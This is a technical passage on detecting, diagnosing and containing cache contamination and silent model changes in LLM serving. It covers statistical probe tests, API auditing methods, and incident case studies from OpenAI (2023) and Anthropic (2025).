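The earlier experiments suggest some values for r. With mixed weight precisions, 34 of 40 answers changed in some way. With opposite adapters, 32 of 100 changed from right to wrong. With two 7-billion-parameter checkpoints trained on opposite rules, accuracy fell by about 5 points. Checkpoints that mostly agree would give an even lower r.

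| How the operator recognises an affected probe | r | Probes at 1.5% | Probes at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance label in the response record | 100% | 199 | 29 |
| Any change in the text, with mixed precisions | 85% | 234 | 34 |
| Wrong answer, with opposite adapters | 32% | 623 | 93 |
| Wrong answer, with opposite 7-billion-parameter checkpoints | 5% | 3,993 | 598 |

Reading the provenance label takes thousands fewer probes than grading the answers. Grading also causes false alarms. If a healthy server fails 1% of probes by chance, 199 probes will produce at least one failure 86% of the time. The operator should replay a failed probe before raising an alarm.

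The formula also assumes that the fault is spread evenly. During a rollout, a new server with an empty local cache may load stale state on every request while the others load almost none. Any number of probes sent only to the older servers would miss the fault, but a single probe to the new server could reveal it.

### Tests for outsiders

A customer of an API has no response records and usually sees only text. Researchers have developed several tests that such a customer can run, mainly to find out whether a provider has quietly replaced or compressed a model.

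*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an API's answers with answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token, and checks whether answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights, 77.4% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. One or two false alarms would be likely among 31 faithful endpoints, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

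Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" repeatedly and compare the average log-probabilities of the first output token. They report accuracy as *AUC*, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of very small changes, their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the 2024 test. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, the method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned.

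*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of one token. It searches for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place at temperature 0, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. When two tokens tie, three new samples all show the same token a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³) even if nothing has changed. Ten samples reduce this to 0.2%. The researchers used five prompts with three samples each, and in live monitoring they counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

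Contamination during a rollout often affects only some requests, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a similar case, in which a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the genuine model and measures how surprising each answer is to it, using

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise is the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. If the model's own answers would average 40 with a standard deviation of 4, an answer with 54 has z = 3.5. The auditor first picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which absorbs most harmless differences in settings, and then counts the answers with z above 3.

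With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints. Detection of the main substitute varied with the model and the length of the answers:

| Share of requests replaced | Qwen, short answers | Qwen, long answers | Gemma, short answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 19% | 29% | 95% |
| 10% | 33% | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| 25% | 73% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

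When the researchers calibrated the 2024 test for the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% replacements in the short-answer settings. The test in *API-TAIL* almost never detected replacements in long answers, even at 25%, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform. A new version that reads stale state may be even harder to recognise, because the right model still writes the answer, but the experiments did not cover this case.

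### Why these tests do not reveal the cause

All these tests measure whether the distribution of answers has changed. New weights, compression, a different system prompt, different GPUs and contamination can each change that distribution. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, and state that their method cannot distinguish model updates from infrastructure changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

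A public record can show why an endpoint changed. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues detected changes on eight of 53 endpoints over 23 days. According to Together AI's changelog, one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

A harmless improvement to the service could trigger a false alarm. Ties between tokens are visible partly because rounding varies with the batch. If a provider turned on a deterministic mode, some tied prompts would start giving the same answer every time, and the test might report a new model although the weights had not changed.

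A result also applies only to the prompts in the test. *KBF* (2026), which audits APIs with factual questions, says that a rejection indicates an inconsistency with the reference endpoint under the tested conditions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the 2024 test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving. This limitation is especially severe for contamination because the two cheapest tests use one-letter prompts. These are too short to fill a chunk in a shared cache tier, so the tests could detect new weights but would probably miss stale cache entries. A customer who suspects contamination should test with the long prompts their application sends.

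If the weights are public, customers can send requests at temperature 0, where no random seed is involved, and replay the answers through a copy of the model, as in *DiFR*. This helps narrow down the cause by showing which answers and tokens differ from what the model would produce, but it still doesn't show why they differ.

### OpenAI, March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a leak through shared state outside the model. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reached it through a pool of reusable connections. A server sent a request over a connection, read the reply, and returned the connection to the pool.

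A bug in the library redis-py could deliver one user's data to another when a request was cancelled. Suppose Anna's browser asks for her chat titles, and the server cancels the request after sending it but before reading the reply. The connection goes back to the pool with Anna's titles still unread. Ben's request then uses the same connection and receives them.

The leftover data usually had the wrong type and caused a server error, but when the type matched, the reply looked valid. A KV cache entry from another model version can likewise go unnoticed if its vectors have the expected shape.

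At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancelled requests. Some users then saw titles from other people's chat histories, and may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. It did not say in its account of the incident who first reported the titles.

Only a deeper investigation revealed that the same bug might have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that very few people's data actually reached someone else. The obvious symptom that led to the bug's discovery did not show how far the damage went. Some of the data had gone out in subscription emails to the wrong people, which a search of chat answers would not have found.

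OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check works even if another fault mixes up the connections, because it examines the data itself.

### Anthropic, August and September 2025

The three bugs in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also produced wrong output without a clear error, but none of them involved shared runtime state:

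| Fault | Kind | Period | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens | Routing | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Worse answers |
| A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Computation | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | Computation | From late August; rolled back on 4 and 12 September | Worse answers that varied from one request to the next |

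The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the hourly share peaked at 16% two days later. Because routing was sticky, once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had persistent problems while others had none.

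Anthropic exposed the compiler bug in August 2025 by removing a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a problem with missing tokens. Its engineers believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a different bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

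User complaints, the first sign of trouble, began in early August. They looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only when they became more frequent late in the month. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had identified the root causes.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

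Response records would have helped most with the routing error, because searching them for short requests on long-context servers would have found it without anyone judging an answer. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, sending 373 probes and recording which server handled each one would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request. The records could also have shown which complaints came from TPU servers, but they would not have explained the compiler bug.

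Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, develop evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and build tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the fast token search with an exact one.

### Finding the cause

Suppose a customer complains that the bank's new assistant quoted an overdraft fee that no longer exists. The operator can work through the possible causes in an order that starts with the records and leaves the slow experiments until last:

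1. Check whether a model ran at all. If a response cache returned a stored answer, its version label shows whether the answer was out of date.
2. Compare the router's choice with the fingerprints of the weights and adapter that ran. A mismatch means misrouting or a wrong adapter slot.
3. Compare the fingerprints with the deployment log. If they changed with a planned release, and the new version gives the same answer on a clean server, the complaint concerns an intended update.
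4. Look up the provenance of every cache entry the answer used. An entry from another version, or from a tenant outside the sharing group, establishes contamination, though a replay still has to show whether it changed the answer.
5. Replay the request on an isolated server with the same version and an empty cache. A difference within the noise limit is numerical noise. If the wrong answer returns with nearly the same probabilities, it is probably an ordinary model error.
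6. If the difference is larger than the noise limit, repeat the original traffic with the prefix cache off, and then with deterministic mode on. If turning off the cache removes the fault, stale or misplaced entries are the likely cause. If only deterministic mode removes it, the cause is probably rounding or a kernel that depends on the batch size.

An isolated server used to check for a fault may have the same fault. A replay on the same TPUs with the same compiler might have reproduced the missing tokens in Anthropic's case and made them look like a model error. The code gave correct results on CPUs, so the operator should repeat a suspicious replay on different hardware or with a separate implementation.

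The order also matters because several faults can be present at once. An operator who stops at the first fault that explains some of the complaints may leave the others in place. After a fix, the operator should check whether the remaining complaints have anything else in common, such as a server type or a release date.

### Containing the damage

Once contamination looks likely, the operator should stop the sharing before finding the exact cause. If the fault is between versions, the operator can turn off reads and writes to the shared tier or give each version a new namespace. Either change will make replies start more slowly, and the service may need to limit traffic. If the fault is inside one process, turning off the tier is not enough, and the affected servers have to stop taking requests. A leak between customers can justify taking the whole service offline, as OpenAI did.

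The operator next preserves evidence, because flushing the cache deletes its entries and restarting the servers clears their memory. The operator copies the response records, the deployment log, the exact timing of requests, and the suspicious cache entries with their keys and labels. If capacity allows, the operator also takes one affected server out of service but leaves it running. This material may contain customers' text, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

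The operator then flushes every cache that could hold affected state, including those in host memory and the shared tier, and any response and semantic caches. The operator must also delete entries that a correct server built on contaminated ones. If the provenance labels do not cover the whole prefix, flushing everything is safer than selecting entries to delete. Restarting the engines clears wrong adapter slots, block tables and connections, which a cache flush may leave in place.

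Once clean servers are available, the operator uses the records to select the affected requests and replays them. Most of the new answers will probably not differ in any important way, so the bank can concentrate on customers whose answer about a fee or a deadline changed. If an assistant can also take actions, such as making a payment, the operator must check what it did, because correcting an answer does not reverse a payment.

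The notice a customer needs depends on the fault. A customer who received a wrong answer needs the correct one, while a customer whose text or personal data may have reached another user needs to know which data, during what period, and how certain the operator is. OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the users it had to notify. An operator without such records has to notify everyone who was active during the affected period.

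An operator can restore service in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), the status log from that week, shows that ChatGPT came back while chat history was still unavailable. The operator can first resume answering requests with all sharing off, then restore the local caches, and finally the shared tier. Before each step, it should repeat the test that reproduces the fault, using enough probes to detect the fault at the rate measured during the incident.
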